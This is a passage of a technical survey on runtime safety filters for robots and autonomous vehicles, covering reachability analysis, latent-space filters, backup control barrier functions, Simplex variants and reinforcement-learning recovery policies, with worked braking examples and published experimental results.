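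### Why the exact calculation stays small

The standard method stores V at every point of a grid. With N points for each of D state variables, the grid has N^D points, and the computer has to update V at every one of them many times. At 100 points per variable, two variables need 10,000 points, four need 100 million and ten need 10²⁰. *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics* cites a four-variable calculation that took three days and calls exact computation intractable beyond five variables.

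Fisac and colleagues avoided this problem by treating vertical flight separately. An on-board controller stabilized the quadrotor's sideways motion, so the calculation needed only altitude and vertical speed. The computer stored the results in a table, so each safety check during flight was fast. Kim and colleagues used a four-variable example to compare filters that need less computation with an exact solution, measuring how much of the viability kernel those filters recover.

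Reachability can also handle some larger problems. *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2021) describes a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables that flies a figure of eight. When wind appears in one corner of the room, the supervisor immediately shrinks the permitted set to a more cautious level of V and keeps the quadrotor inside it until the computer finishes a new analysis that includes the wind.

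### Replacing the grid with a neural network

A neural network can estimate V without storing a grid. The usual approach trains a function Q(x, u) to estimate the worst future margin after action u. As *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (2025) explains, V is then the largest Q over all actions, and the backup policy takes the action that achieves it.

Training usually includes a discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, use a form that amounts to

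V(x) = (1 − γ) l(x) + γ min{ l(x), max_u V(next state) }.

The discount makes repeated updates converge to a single answer, but it also changes the problem slightly. With γ = 0.99, a present margin of 10 and a future value of −0.05 give V ≈ +0.05, so a state from which failure is unavoidable can count as safe. This error shrinks as γ approaches 1. The network adds approximation errors.

Nakamura and colleagues measured the combined effect on a problem small enough to solve exactly. A simulated car drives at a constant 1 m/s and has to steer around a circular obstacle. They tested two networks from 250 starting states where the exact backup always avoids a collision. A network that received the car's true position and heading avoided a collision from 246 of them, and one that received camera images and the heading did so from 240. Replacing the exact solution with a network therefore loses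 the guarantee even when the state is known perfectly.

As a monitor, the image-based network misclassified unrecoverable states as safe less often than the other network did, at 0.3% of all states tested compared with 1.1%. But it misclassified safe states as unsafe more often, at 2.1% compared with 0.8%. The same training can therefore produce a good monitor and a weaker backup.

### Recoverable sets from camera images

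Some failures are easy to see but hard to write as a formula. Nakamura and colleagues wanted a robot arm to handle an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. No practical set of state variables describes every sweet in a soft bag, so they ran the reachability calculation inside a world model, a learned model that compresses camera images into a list of numbers (the latent state) and predicts how each action will change them.

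The safety margin is also learned, by a classifier trained on images labelled safe or failed. The calculation then simulates actions using the world model's predictions, so the robot can learn the backup without spilling more sweets. *AnySafe* (2025) makes the constraint adjustable by treating many different images as possible failures during training, so that a user can specify what to avoid by supplying an image at run time.

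Several parts of the original guarantee are lost. The equation that Nakamura and colleagues use has no opponent. It averages over the world model's predictions, so a rare but disastrous outcome may hardly affect V, though they note that a designer could use the worst of several predictions instead. Any remaining assurance applies only to the world as the training data represent it. When the researchers trained the simulated car's world model without right turns, the filter classified states as unsafe if a right turn was the only way out. That error was cautious, but a filter whose world model was trained without slippery surfaces could classify unsafe states as safe.

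The latent state can also omit information the filter needs. A single photograph taken 12 m from the wall looks the same at 10 m/s as at 14 m/s, although the vehicle can stop in time only at the lower speed. A filter that receives only this photograph must stop the vehicle at both speeds or at neither. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) proposes a way to measure how much unnecessary caution this missing information causes. It compares three designs: training the filter on top of a finished world model, including the safety labels in the world model's training, and adding a separate image encoder trained only on those labels.

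In a simulated test by Nakamura and colleagues, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could touch and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over. The task policy had already been trained with a penalty for toppling blocks. The researchers also tried a safety critic at two risk thresholds, and they ran each setup from 50 random starting positions.

| Setup | Lifted safely | Toppled a block | Neither |
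|---|---|---|---|
| Task policy alone | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Safety critic, 10% risk threshold | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Safety critic, 5% risk threshold | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent reachability filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The reachability filter reduced failures without stopping the robot from doing its job, but a block still fell in one run out of five. The researchers set the filter's takeover threshold at 0.4 instead of the theoretical zero to leave room for errors and delays. In a recorded failure, the filter flagged the blocks' fall as unavoidable 14 steps before the classifier detected it.

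For the Skittles task, the researchers trained the world model on 1,300 recorded attempts, including 150 demonstrations that spilled sweets. When a person controlling the arm remotely pulled the closed end of the bag up sharply, the filter overrode the movement. It slowed side-to-side movements and did not interfere with a safe grip on the open end. The researchers then tested two policies learned from human demonstrations, one careful and one careless, running each 15 times with the filter and 15 times without it. The careful policy spilled one sweet in each set of 15 runs. Without the filter, the careless policy often spilled about 85% of the bag. With the filter, it still spilled in some runs, but all but one of those spills were less than 5% of the bag.

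## Proofs from simulating the backup at run time

A monitor can check whether a state is recoverable by simulating the backup from the state the system is about to enter, so it does not need a map of every recoverable state. The state is recoverable if the simulated system satisfies every safety constraint along the way and ends in the terminal safe set. Hobbs and colleagues call a safe set explicit if engineers can write it down in advance, and implicit if a known backup defines it through simulation. They note that such simulations have only recently become fast enough to run on board more complex machines.

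A simulation follows a single path, so it does not need the grid that limits exact reachability calculations to about five state variables. One case study below has 240 state variables. However, the result applies only to the simulated backup, which may not be the best one.

### How far ahead to simulate

The simulation has to run until the system reaches the terminal safe set. Full braking from 10 m/s takes two seconds. If the monitor simulates only one second, the vehicle is still moving at 5 m/s at the end, so the test fails however far away the wall is. With a one-second horizon, the monitor can certify only speeds of up to 5 m/s.

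Dropping the terminal condition would be dangerous. Suppose the monitor checks only that the vehicle doesn't hit the wall within one second. A vehicle 8 m from the wall passes, because after a second of braking it is still 0.5 m away. But it is then moving at 5 m/s and needs another 2.5 m to stop, so it hits the wall.

With a horizon of zero, the implicit safe set is the terminal safe set. The implicit set grows as the horizon lengthens, as long as the model is accurate. In the wall example, it stops growing once the horizon is long enough for the vehicle to brake to a stop from its top speed.

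### Control barrier functions

The simplest use of the simulation is a yes-or-no test, but it can also produce the small corrections that control barrier functions make. A control barrier function h(x) is zero or positive inside the set that the system must stay in, and negative outside it. At every state in the set, some available action u must satisfy

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)),

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes. The designer chooses α, which must be zero at zero and increase from there. With α(h) = 2h, for example, h may fall by at most twice its own value per second. It can approach zero but never cross it, so any controller that always obeys the inequality keeps the system in the set.

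The margin m = d − v²/10, where d is the distance to the wall, is a control barrier function because full braking keeps it constant. The distance alone does not qualify, since it changes at the rate −v whatever the brakes do at that instant. At 4 m from the wall and 10 m/s, the inequality for d becomes −10 ≥ −8, which is false for every action.

The filter then searches for the permitted action u closest to the task policy's action, u_task, by minimising ‖u − u_task‖² subject to the inequality and the limits of the motors and brakes. This is a quadratic program, an optimisation with a squared objective and linear constraints, which standard solvers handle quickly.

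### Finding the margin by simulation

For most machines, nobody has a formula like m. A backup control barrier function replaces it with the smallest safety margin along the simulated backup path:

h_B(x) = min{ h_S(φ(T, x)), min over τ from 0 to T of h_C(φ(τ, x)) }.

Here φ(τ, x) is the state τ seconds into the simulation, h_C measures the margin to the safety constraints, and h_S measures how far inside the terminal safe set the path ends. The implicit safe set consists of all states where h_B is zero or more. For the vehicle 12 m from the wall, m is the smallest simulated distance, which is 2 m.

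The quadratic program also needs to know how the present action would shift the simulated path. This information comes from the sensitivity matrix Φ(τ, x), which gives the change in the state at time τ for a small change in the starting state. The constraint for each simulated moment is

∇h_C(φ(τ, x)) · Φ(τ, x) · ẋ ≥ −α(h_C(φ(τ, x))),

where ẋ is the present rate of change of the state and depends on u. A matching constraint applies to h_S at the end of the path.

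In the wall example, adding 1 m/s to the starting speed brings the vehicle τ metres closer to the wall after τ seconds. The constraint becomes −v + τu ≥ −α(simulated distance), where u is the braking applied now. The table shows results for a vehicle 12 m from the wall moving at 10 m/s, with α(h) = 2h.

| Time into the simulated stop | Simulated distance to the wall | Braking required now |
|---|---|---|
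| 0 s | 12 m | none |
| 0.5 s | 7.6 m | none |
| 1 s | 4.5 m | 1.0 m/s² |
| 1.5 s | 2.6 m | 3.2 m/s² |
| 2 s | 2.0 m | 3.0 m/s² |

If the task policy proposes holding the vehicle's speed, the filter brakes at 3.2 m/s² instead. The vehicle executes the full-braking policy only if the constraints allow nothing gentler. Applying the inequality directly to m would require braking at only 3.0 m/s². Kim and colleagues explain that the method constrains each simulated moment separately, which is sufficient for safety but can be stricter than constraining the minimum.

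The choice of α matters more here than it does with an explicit formula. With α(h) = h, the condition at one second would require 5.5 m/s² of braking, more than the brakes can deliver, even though the vehicle can still stop 2 m short of the wall. The theory guarantees that a suitable α exists, but the designer has to find it.

The monitor can check only a finite number of moments, so the vehicle might break a constraint between two of them. *Disturbance-Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions* (van Wijk, Coogan and colleagues, 2024) gives a safety margin that rules this out. It equals half the time step multiplied by the fastest rate at which the simulated margin could change. For a vehicle limited to 10 m/s, the formula gives 2.8 m with half-second steps and 0.11 m with steps of 0.02 s.

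### Model Predictive Shielding and gatekeeper

Model Predictive Shielding keeps the all-or-nothing takeover. At each check, the monitor simulates the task policy for one control period and then the backup to the end of its horizon. If the whole path satisfies the constraints and ends in the terminal safe set, the task policy keeps control for that period. Otherwise, the backup takes over immediately.

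The induction from the Simplex proof also applies here. If an action passes the test, the backup works from the next state. If the next test fails, the backup starts from that state and follows the path the monitor has already checked. In the wall example, the backup takes over at exactly the same point as it did with the earlier test of the proposed action, but the monitor needs no formula for the recoverable set.

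The single-period test can reject a safe plan, such as the earlier turn into a side road 9 m before the wall. When the vehicle is 14 m from the wall, the monitor simulates half a second of driving, which brings the vehicle to 9 m, and then straight-line braking, which needs 10 m. The plan fails the test, so the vehicle brakes even though the turn would have avoided the wall.

A method called gatekeeper searches for a later switch to the backup. It simulates the task policy for the longest time allowed, say three seconds, followed by the backup. If that path fails, it tries slightly shorter times until one passes. The task policy keeps control if any switching time greater than zero passes. In the example, a switch after the turn would probably pass, because the vehicle could then brake in the side road.

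This freedom weakens one advantage of Simplex, whose proof assumes nothing about the task policy. During the turn, the vehicle passes through states from which straight-line braking would fail. If the task policy abandons the turn 9 m from the wall, the backup can no longer prevent a crash. The guarantee therefore requires a task policy whose behavior the monitor can predict until the switch. This may be possible for a fixed control law, but not for a human driver.

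### Black-Box Simplex

Both of these methods assume that the backup keeps the system in the terminal safe set once it gets there. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that needs no prior proof about the backup. Its monitor always stores one complete plan that it has already checked, and the system executes commands only from that plan.

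In each control period, the task policy proposes a command. The backup generates a plan that begins with this command, continues with the backup's own commands, and ends with a command that the system can repeat forever. The monitor simulates the plan and stores it if it is permanently safe. Otherwise, it keeps the previous plan. The system then executes the first command of the stored plan and saves the rest for the next period.

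Suppose the vehicle is 16 m from the wall at 10 m/s, and the task policy proposes holding its speed for half a second. The backup adds two seconds of full braking and then keeps the brakes on. This plan stops the vehicle 1 m from the wall, so the monitor stores it. Half a second later, at 11 m, the backup software crashes and produces no new plan. The vehicle executes the remaining commands in the stored plan and stops 1 m from the wall.

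The safety theorem assumes that the system starts with a safe plan and that the monitor accepts only permanently safe plans. The stored plan is then always safe from the current state, because the monitor replaces it only with another safe plan, and the rest of the plan is still safe after the system executes the first command. If a check takes too long, the monitor can abandon it and use the stored plan, which is safe by the same argument.

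A monitor that rejected every new plan would also satisfy this theorem, so Mehmood and colleagues prove a second one, which they call transparency. The task policy keeps full control if each of its commands leaves some safe continuation, if the backup finds a safe continuation whenever one exists, and if the monitor accepts every safe plan. A poor backup therefore reduces task performance but not safety.

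In their first case study, simulated robots start on a circle and swap sides. Both the task policy and the backup rely on a numerical optimiser that may not find a good answer, and the researchers cut its computing time short to provoke errors. With seven robots, the backup at one point proposed paths that crossed. The monitor rejected them, and the stored plan kept the robots apart. With 12 robots, the monitor rejected new plans ten times, but every robot reached its target. No two robots came closer than 1.724 units, just above the required 1.7.

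The second case study simulates groups of F-16s flying towards each other across a circle. The backup uses neural networks derived from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and the researchers adapted it from pairs of aircraft to larger groups. The networks alone were unsafe in a test with three aircraft. They let two aircraft pass within 175 ft of each other, and anything under 500 ft counts as a near mid-air collision. Black-Box Simplex, with a required separation of 1,500 ft, kept the aircraft at least 1,602 ft apart.

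With four aircraft, the networks were safe both alone and with Black-Box Simplex. On their own, they produced much larger detours, keeping aircraft at least 5,342 ft apart, compared with 1,600 ft with Black-Box Simplex. With 15 aircraft, the networks alone caused a collision, while Black-Box Simplex kept every pair at least 1,500.5 ft apart. The aircraft ended up circling as if on a roundabout, although nobody had programmed them to do so.

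These demonstrations cover individual scenarios, with one monitor checking a joint plan for all the aircraft. On a laptop, the software simulated one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time. At that rate, if it simulated 15 aircraft one after another, it could cover only about seven seconds of flight for each in a two-second control period. Checking longer plans in real time would need parallel processing or faster code.

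### Where each filter leaves the task policy alone

Kim and colleagues compare backup control barrier functions, Model Predictive Shielding and gatekeeper by the set of states in which each filter leaves the task policy's action unchanged. A filter with a larger set intervenes in fewer states.

One theorem shows that gatekeeper accepts the task policy's action wherever Model Predictive Shielding does. If switching to the backup after one period works, gatekeeper's search finds that switching time or a later one. Gatekeeper also accepts the action in some cases where Model Predictive Shielding rejects it, as in the side road example.

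A second theorem compares gatekeeper with the barrier method. If the barrier method doesn't intervene at a state or at any nearby state in the implicit safe set, the system moves for a short time exactly as it would without the filter. It is still in the implicit safe set afterwards, so a switch to the backup would work, and gatekeeper accepts the action. The argument fails at the edge of the region where the barrier method doesn't intervene, because the method may start to intervene an instant later. The argument also relies on arbitrarily short switching times, while a real implementation tests only whole control periods.

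The researchers then ran two driving-like simulations, with five random starting conditions for each. In the first, a robot must travel down a narrow hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly sweeps through at twice the robot's top speed. The backup policy steers the robot into a pocket in the side wall. In the second, a car follows a clear motorway lane, and its backup policy crosses a lane containing another vehicle to reach an empty one.

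| Filter | Hallway: task policy's action unchanged | Hallway: reached the goal | Motorway: task policy's action unchanged | Average computing time, hallway and motorway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup control barrier function | 28.8% | no | 60.8% | 10.3 ms and 27.9 ms |
| Model Predictive Shielding | 55.3% | no | 67.5% | 1.3 ms and 2.6 ms |
| gatekeeper | 87.5% | yes | 100% | 10.9 ms and 3.6 ms |
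| gatekeeper, testing all switching times in parallel | 87.5% | yes | 100% | 1.3 ms and 3.0 ms |

In the hallway, the barrier method and Model Predictive Shielding kept sending the robot back to the pocket whenever the obstacle approached. With gatekeeper, the robot let the obstacle pass once and then drove to the goal, which is also a terminal safe set. On the motorway, the barrier method and Model Predictive Shielding changed lanes even though the lane ahead was clear. They reacted to whether the escape route would stay open, although the task policy did not need to escape.

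Kim and colleagues call this problem "safety evaluation on backup". It is especially visible in these scenarios because each backup has to travel elsewhere to be safe. A motorway backup that simply braked in its own lane might have caused far fewer interventions. The percentages therefore illustrate the problem but are little guide to its size in ordinary driving. The advantage of gatekeeper also depends on its search, because it behaves almost like Model Predictive Shielding if it looks only a short way ahead or tests few switching times.

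### When the simulation is wrong

When the model leaves something out, as it did with the delivery robot's wheel slip, one remedy is to bound the error in the simulated path and keep the path at least that far from every constraint.

van Wijk and colleagues do this for the barrier method. If unmodelled effects change the state at a rate of at most ξ, and the backup's equations amplify small differences at a rate of at most L, the real and simulated states differ after τ seconds by at most

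(ξ/L)(e^{Lτ} − 1).

For the braking vehicle, L is 1 per second. If the brakes can fall short by 0.1 m/s², the real stopping distance from 10 m/s grows by only 0.2 m, but the formula requires a clearance of 1.1 m at the end of a 2.5-second simulation and 14.7 m at the end of a five-second one. A longer horizon never hurts when the model is perfect, but with model error it eventually shrinks the set of states that the monitor can certify. Van Wijk and colleagues also found, in a simulated braking problem of the same form, that the set grew with the horizon only up to a point.

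The bound is much tighter if the backup makes neighbouring paths converge, because old errors then shrink. Such a bound was tested on a simulated spacecraft that must not rotate faster than 1 radian per second. Under a changing disturbance, the spacecraft exceeded the limit several times with the standard filter but never with the robust one. In some states the robust quadratic program may have no solution, and the backup then takes over until one exists again. The proof also covers these periods, as long as the backup can keep the system in the terminal safe set under every disturbance within the assumed limit.

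Black-Box Simplex handles uncertainty by computing every state that the stored commands could lead to. This set grows over time because the commands are fixed in advance and can't correct for errors. For seven robots with 28 state variables in total, Mehmood and colleagues did the computation in about 2 ms on a laptop. Their robots have linear equations, however, and the same computation is much harder for a nonlinear model such as the F-16's.

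A monitor that always assumes the worst disturbance is more cautious than necessary when the actual disturbance is steady. In *Uncertainty Estimators for Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions*, van Wijk, Daş and colleagues (2026) let the system estimate the disturbance from the difference between its predicted and measured motion. The monitor includes this estimate in its simulation and needs a margin only for the remaining error. If the shortfall in braking is constant and the estimator reduces its error at a rate of 2 per second, the required clearance falls from 14.7 m to 2 m after one second. In simulations of the braking problem, the new filter stayed safe and permitted higher speeds than the worst-case version, while a filter that ignored the disturbance failed to stay safe. The proof requires known limits on the disturbance and on how fast it changes, and the example estimator also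 needs exact measurements of the state.

The standard barrier method already requires a lot of computation, and estimating the disturbance adds more. A plain simulation of a system with n state variables solves n equations. The sensitivity matrix adds n² more, and the estimator's exact version adds another n². For one F-16 with 16 variables, this means 16 equations for a plain simulation, 272 for the standard barrier method and 528 with the estimator. Model Predictive Shielding and gatekeeper don't need sensitivities, which helps explain why Model Predictive Shielding was about eight to ten times faster than the barrier method in the comparison.

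### Enlarging the certified set

The backup must bring the system to the terminal safe set from as far away as possible and keep it there, with a proof that it never commands more than the motors can deliver. These requirements can conflict because keeping the system there within those limits often calls for a gentle controller, which can recover the system from few states.

van Wijk, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizations of Backup Control Barrier Functions*, assign the jobs to separate controllers. An aggressive one brings the system back, and control passes smoothly to the verified one near the terminal safe set. The aggressive controller needs no proof of its own, because the simulation checks whether it gets the system there. If it works badly, the certified set may shrink to the terminal safe set, but the guarantee still holds.

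The filter can also adjust the aggressive controller's settings during operation to move the end of the simulated path deeper into the terminal safe set. In a simulated landing between two walls, the standard method stopped the quadrotor well short of its goal. Using separate controllers brought it much closer, and adjusting the settings let it land. All three versions stayed safe.

Another way to enlarge the set is to combine several backups, as the delivery robot did with its two speeds. The system is safe if at least one backup would work, but a quadratic program normally enforces all its constraints at once, which would require every backup to work. *SafeSpace* (Ong, van Wijk and colleagues, 2026) adds a variable that relaxes the constraints of the backups that the system is not currently relying on. If the remaining constraints are compatible where two backups are equally good, the action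 changes continuously as the system moves from one backup's region to another's. In simulations of spacecraft with very weak actuators, each backup alone covered only a small region, but the combined region was significantly larger than the one from a standard control barrier function.

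## Experiments with recovery policies learned by reinforcement learning

The methods described so far mostly need a model that predicts the machine's next state and a precise statement of the constraints. Engineers often use reinforcement learning because they have neither. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and adjusts its policy to collect more reward over time. An agent learning to drive the vehicle would start with no information about how well the brakes work or what happens at the wall, and would have to learn both by driving.

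Without a model, a monitor can't simulate the backup, so the system has to learn from experience how to do the task, how to get back to safety and when to switch between the two. Most designs use a Q-function, Q(x, u), which estimates the total future reward if the agent takes action u in state x and then follows a given policy.

### Learning to undo the task

In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained a second policy to reset a robot after every training attempt so that people wouldn't have to. After the task policy makes an attempt, this recovery policy, called the reset policy, earns reward for returning the system to something like its starting state.

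The reset policy's Q-function also serves as the monitor. Before the robot carries out a proposed action, the monitor checks Q_reset(x, u), and the reset policy takes over if this value is below a threshold, Q_min. If a successful reset earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0, the value is the probability that the reset will succeed. With a threshold of 0.4, the task policy may not take any action that has less than a 40% chance of being reversed. Early in training, the reset policy can return only from nearby states, so it takes over before the robot has gone far, but as it improves, the task policy can take the robot farther.

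A failed reset doesn't show whether the damage is permanent or the reset policy isn't good enough yet, so the monitor allows a fixed number of attempts and then requests a "hard reset", in which a person puts everything back.

Q-functions are least reliable in states the agent has never visited. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore usually trained 20 of them from different random starting weights, and the reset policy took over if even one gave a value below the threshold. In a small grid world, this pessimistic rule kept the agent from solving the task at high thresholds, while a rule that let the reset policy take over only when every value was below the threshold allowed the agent to explore efficiently. On simulated robots, the choice of rule made little difference, but with only one Q-function, the agent failed to learn a pushing task and still needed many hard resets.

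The main experiments used five simulated tasks and five random seeds. In the pushing task, the method needed half as many hard resets as ordinary training and eventually earned the same reward, though it learned somewhat more slowly. In a task where a simulated cheetah could run off a cliff, the method needed about a tenth as many hard resets and earned more reward, probably because the cheetah spent less time at the bottom. Allowing four reset attempts instead of one cut hard resets in the pushing task by a further factor of 2.5 but reduced the reward by up to 25%.

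In one task, the useful skill was inserting a peg into a hole, and the reset policy learned it. The peg started in the hole, the task policy pulled it out, and the reset policy learned to put it back. As the reset policy improved, it took over with the peg farther from the hole, so the insertions it practised got harder at a suitable pace. An agent that practised only insertion, always starting with the peg outside the hole, never learned the task.

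Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the agent can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state or a similar one. Their method also treats breaking a wine glass as no worse than pushing a block out of reach. Requiring a full reset can be stricter than safety requires. A vehicle that can brake but not reverse could always stop safely before the wall, but it could never return to its start line, so the monitor would not allow it to drive at all.

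### The Recovery RL algorithm

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, drop the requirement to return to the start. Their recovery policy only has to reach a nearby state where a violation is unlikely. The monitor uses a safety critic, which they train to satisfy

Q_risk(x_t, u_t) = c_t + (1 − c_t) γ_risk E[Q_risk(x_{t+1}, u_{t+1})].

Here c_t is 1 if the state at step t violates a constraint and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over what may happen next. A violation ends the attempt, so the factor 1 − c_t removes everything after it. With γ_risk = 1, the critic would estimate the probability of any future violation. The researchers used values between 0.5 and 0.85, which give distant violations less weight.

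The algorithm works as follows:

1. Before the task begins, people collect examples of violations, and the system trains the critic and the recovery policy on them.
2. At each step, the task policy proposes an action, u_task.
3. If Q_risk(x, u_task) is at most a threshold ε_risk, the robot executes the proposed action. Otherwise, it executes the recovery policy's action.
4. The system updates the critic and the recovery policy using the executed action, but it updates the task policy as if its own proposal had gone ahead.

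Thananjeyan and colleagues use the term "recovery set" for the state-action pairs above the threshold, where the backup must act. This is almost the opposite of the recoverable set, which contains the states from which the backup can succeed.

The discount and the threshold limit how early a takeover can happen. In one navigation task, the discount, γ_risk, was 0.8 and the threshold was 0.3. A violation certain to happen in five steps gives a value of 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33, which triggers a takeover, but at six steps the value is 0.26, which does not. In a maze task, where the settings were 0.5 and 0.15, an accurate critic would trigger a takeover at most two steps ahead. Raising γ_risk gives earlier warning, but the researchers found that if it was too high, the critic's risk estimates spread so widely that it could no longer separate safe from unsafe states.

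The recovery policy learns to choose actions that the critic rates as low-risk. Thananjeyan and colleagues tried two versions. The model-free version is a network that outputs an action directly. The model-based version learns to predict the next states, uses those predictions to compare many sequences of actions, and picks the sequence with the lowest total risk.

Pretraining lets people choose where violations happen, but it doesn't avoid them. For the navigation tasks, the researchers repeatedly steered the agent into the nearest obstacle. For a task with blocks, they recorded 20,000 steps, 363 of which were violations. The later violation counts don't include those from pretraining.

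The relabelling in step 4 lets the task policy learn from actions that the recovery policy overrides. Suppose the task policy proposes accelerating towards the wall, and the recovery policy brakes instead. If the system records only that the vehicle braked and slowed down, the task policy learns nothing about its own proposal and may keep making it. With relabelling, the recovery policy becomes part of the task policy's environment, and the task policy learns that proposing to accelerate here makes the vehicle slow down.

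### Successes per violation

Thananjeyan and colleagues tested the algorithm on six simulated tasks with ten seeds each. In four tasks, the agent had to navigate around obstacles or through a maze, in one of them using only camera images. In the other two, a robot arm had to lift a red block without toppling any blocks, and in one it also had to avoid a second, moving arm. The researchers compared the algorithm with ordinary reinforcement learning and with five earlier methods that build safety into the task policy's own training, for example by subtracting a penalty from its reward after each violation.

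The score was the number of successes during training divided by the number of violations, with 1 added to both to avoid division by zero. Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method. But the ratio strongly favours caution. An agent with 99 successes and no violations scores 100, while one with 199 successes and three violations scores 50. The researchers tuned every method to maximise this ratio, so the comparison doesn't show how the methods would rank for a user who cares more about finishing the task. In the task with the moving arm, Recovery RL had fewer successes than the best competitor.

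The model-based recovery policy worked well in all six tasks, but the model-free version did much worse in the two block tasks. Thananjeyan and colleagues suspect that planning several steps ahead compensates for errors in the critic.

They also removed parts of the algorithm one at a time in the simpler block task. The agent rarely succeeded without relabelling. Performance also dropped sharply without pretraining, though pretraining on 1,000 recorded steps was enough for good results. Leaving the critic and recovery policy unchanged after pretraining reduced performance much less. Most of the useful information about danger in this task therefore came from the violations people had staged beforehand.

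The physical test used the da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot adapted for research. The robot used an overhead camera to bring the tip of its arm within 2 mm of a target without touching red obstacles. The researchers ran Recovery RL, ordinary reinforcement learning and one of the five safety methods three times each, and Recovery RL's ratio was about three times that of the next best method. Three runs each is a small sample, because if two methods were equally good, all three runs of the first would beat all three of the second by luck once in 20 comparisons. With ten runs each, this would happen about once in 185,000 comparisons.

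### Violations with the backup already in control

When a violation occurs, either the monitor raised no alarm or the backup was already acting and failed to prevent it. Thananjeyan and colleagues counted how often the recovery policy was active when a violation occurred.

| Task | Model-free recovery policy active | Model-based recovery policy active |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | no figure | no figure |
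| Navigation 2 | no figure | 100% |
| Maze | 83% | 86% |
| Lifting a block | 95% | 98% |
| Lifting a block near a moving arm | 55% | 27% |
| Maze, from camera images | 72% | 58% |
| Surgical robot, from camera images | 0% | not tested |

The entries for the two simplest navigation tasks are unreliable. The Recovery RL paper states that the method never violated a constraint in Navigation 2, yet lists 100% for the model-based version. For Navigation 1, the paper states that violations were extremely rare and that none occurred while the recovery policy was active.

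In the basic block task, the critic had almost always triggered a takeover before a block fell. The recovery policy may still not have been at fault, because the researchers also attribute late alarms to it. If the alarm comes when the vehicle is already too close to the wall to stop, they still count a failure of the recovery policy. The 95% and 98% therefore show that the critic rarely missed a danger completely, but not whether it raised the alarm in time.

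On the surgical robot, every violation happened while the task policy was in control, so a better recovery policy could not have prevented any of them unless the critic had also triggered it. With the model-based version, the same was true of about three-quarters of the violations near the moving arm. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest calling a human supervisor where the critic works but recovery is hard to learn. This would help only if the call came early enough for the person to react.

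### Estimating the backup's own risk

Recovery RL's critic estimates the risk of the system as it runs, with the task policy usually in control and the recovery policy sometimes taking over. The Simplex proof instead depends on whether the backup could keep the system safe if it took over after the next action. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) addresses this question by training a critic on the backup policy alone.

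The two estimates can differ a lot. Suppose the vehicle is 20 m from the wall at 10 m/s. The backup can stop it with 10 m to spare, so its own risk is zero. But if the task policy still drives badly and the monitor often misses the danger, the whole system might crash from there 40% of the time. Recovery RL's critic would then trigger a takeover, although the task policy still has plenty of time to act. Goodall and Belardinelli argue that such a critic intervenes more than necessary.

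RECREG's advantage depends on how well its backup policy has learned. If the task policy has learned to turn into a side road before reaching a wall but the backup can still only brake, RECREG would stop the vehicle, whereas Recovery RL's critic might correctly predict that the turn is safe. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that in small problems the backup eventually becomes as safe as any policy can be if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.

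After relabelling, the task policy may learn that proposing an unsafe action does no harm, because the backup corrects it. RECREG instead gives each rejected action a value of zero. Rewards are never negative in this setting, so zero is the worst possible value, and the task policy learns to propose other actions.

In RECREG, a user sets the highest acceptable probability of a violation, such as 5%, and the monitor divides it among the steps. The task policy may act only if the backup's risk of a violation afterwards is below that step's share. Over 100 steps, equal shares would be 0.05% each, which Goodall and Belardinelli say is usually too cautious. They prove that the total risk is at most 5%, whatever the task policy does, if the monitor's estimates are correct and the backup's risk at the start is within the same limit.

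The written proof appears to omit the risk the backup incurs before the task policy's first permitted action. Suppose the backup faces an unavoidable 4% risk at the start, and the monitor then permits task actions with a combined risk of 2%. The total is nearly 6%, which exceeds the 5% limit. Counting the starting risk separately would still give a guarantee, but the limit would rise to 10% in the worst case.

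If the dynamics are known, the monitor can calculate its estimates exactly, and the guarantee applies from the first step of training. Otherwise, it has to learn them from experience. In one version, the number of times the agent must try each action in each state grows with (H/ε′)²|S|, where H is the number of steps to look ahead, ε′ is the permitted error and |S| is the number of states. For 10 steps, an error of 0.01 and 100 states, this is 100 million tries of each action in each state, ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor. The agent must try dangerous actions this often too, so it has to explore unsafely for a long time before the guarantee applies.

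Goodall and Belardinelli tested RECREG on small simulated problems such as grid worlds and a simple Pac-Man, with ten seeds each. It met the chosen safety limit in almost all of them, with exceptions mainly in the larger ones. The other methods, including Recovery RL, varied more in safety, and those that met the limit often earned less reward. In a separate comparison where both methods had exact knowledge of the dynamics, RECREG earned more reward than an earlier method, ProbShield, in all four problems. In one of them, RECREG's average safety was 95.1%, below the 96% target but within the margin of error.

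For larger problems, RECREG used a learned world model to simulate the backup policy. In the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers, the agent had to follow rules that depend on past events, such as surfacing within 30 steps of picking up a diver. Over five seeds, RECREG earned more reward than the competing methods and rarely broke the rules. Under another set of rules, which included not running out of oxygen, an agent with no safety mechanism also rarely broke the rules, because playing well required following most of them.

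### What simulated tasks leave out

Simulators make parts of the problem easier because they restart instantly after a crash and can measure exactly how far the system is from its starting state or whether a block has tilted by 15 degrees. On the surgical robot, Thananjeyan and colleagues had to train a neural network to recognise collisions, so even the count of violations depended on that network.

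Training with extra seeds doesn't solve this, because it changes the random choices during training but not the simulated physics. Results can be consistent across ten seeds and still be wrong for a real robot. The delivery robot described earlier stayed in its corridor in simulation but at first left it in the real world, even though it had a safety proof for its model. Learned recovery policies usually have no such proof.

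### Taking over when the critic is uncertain

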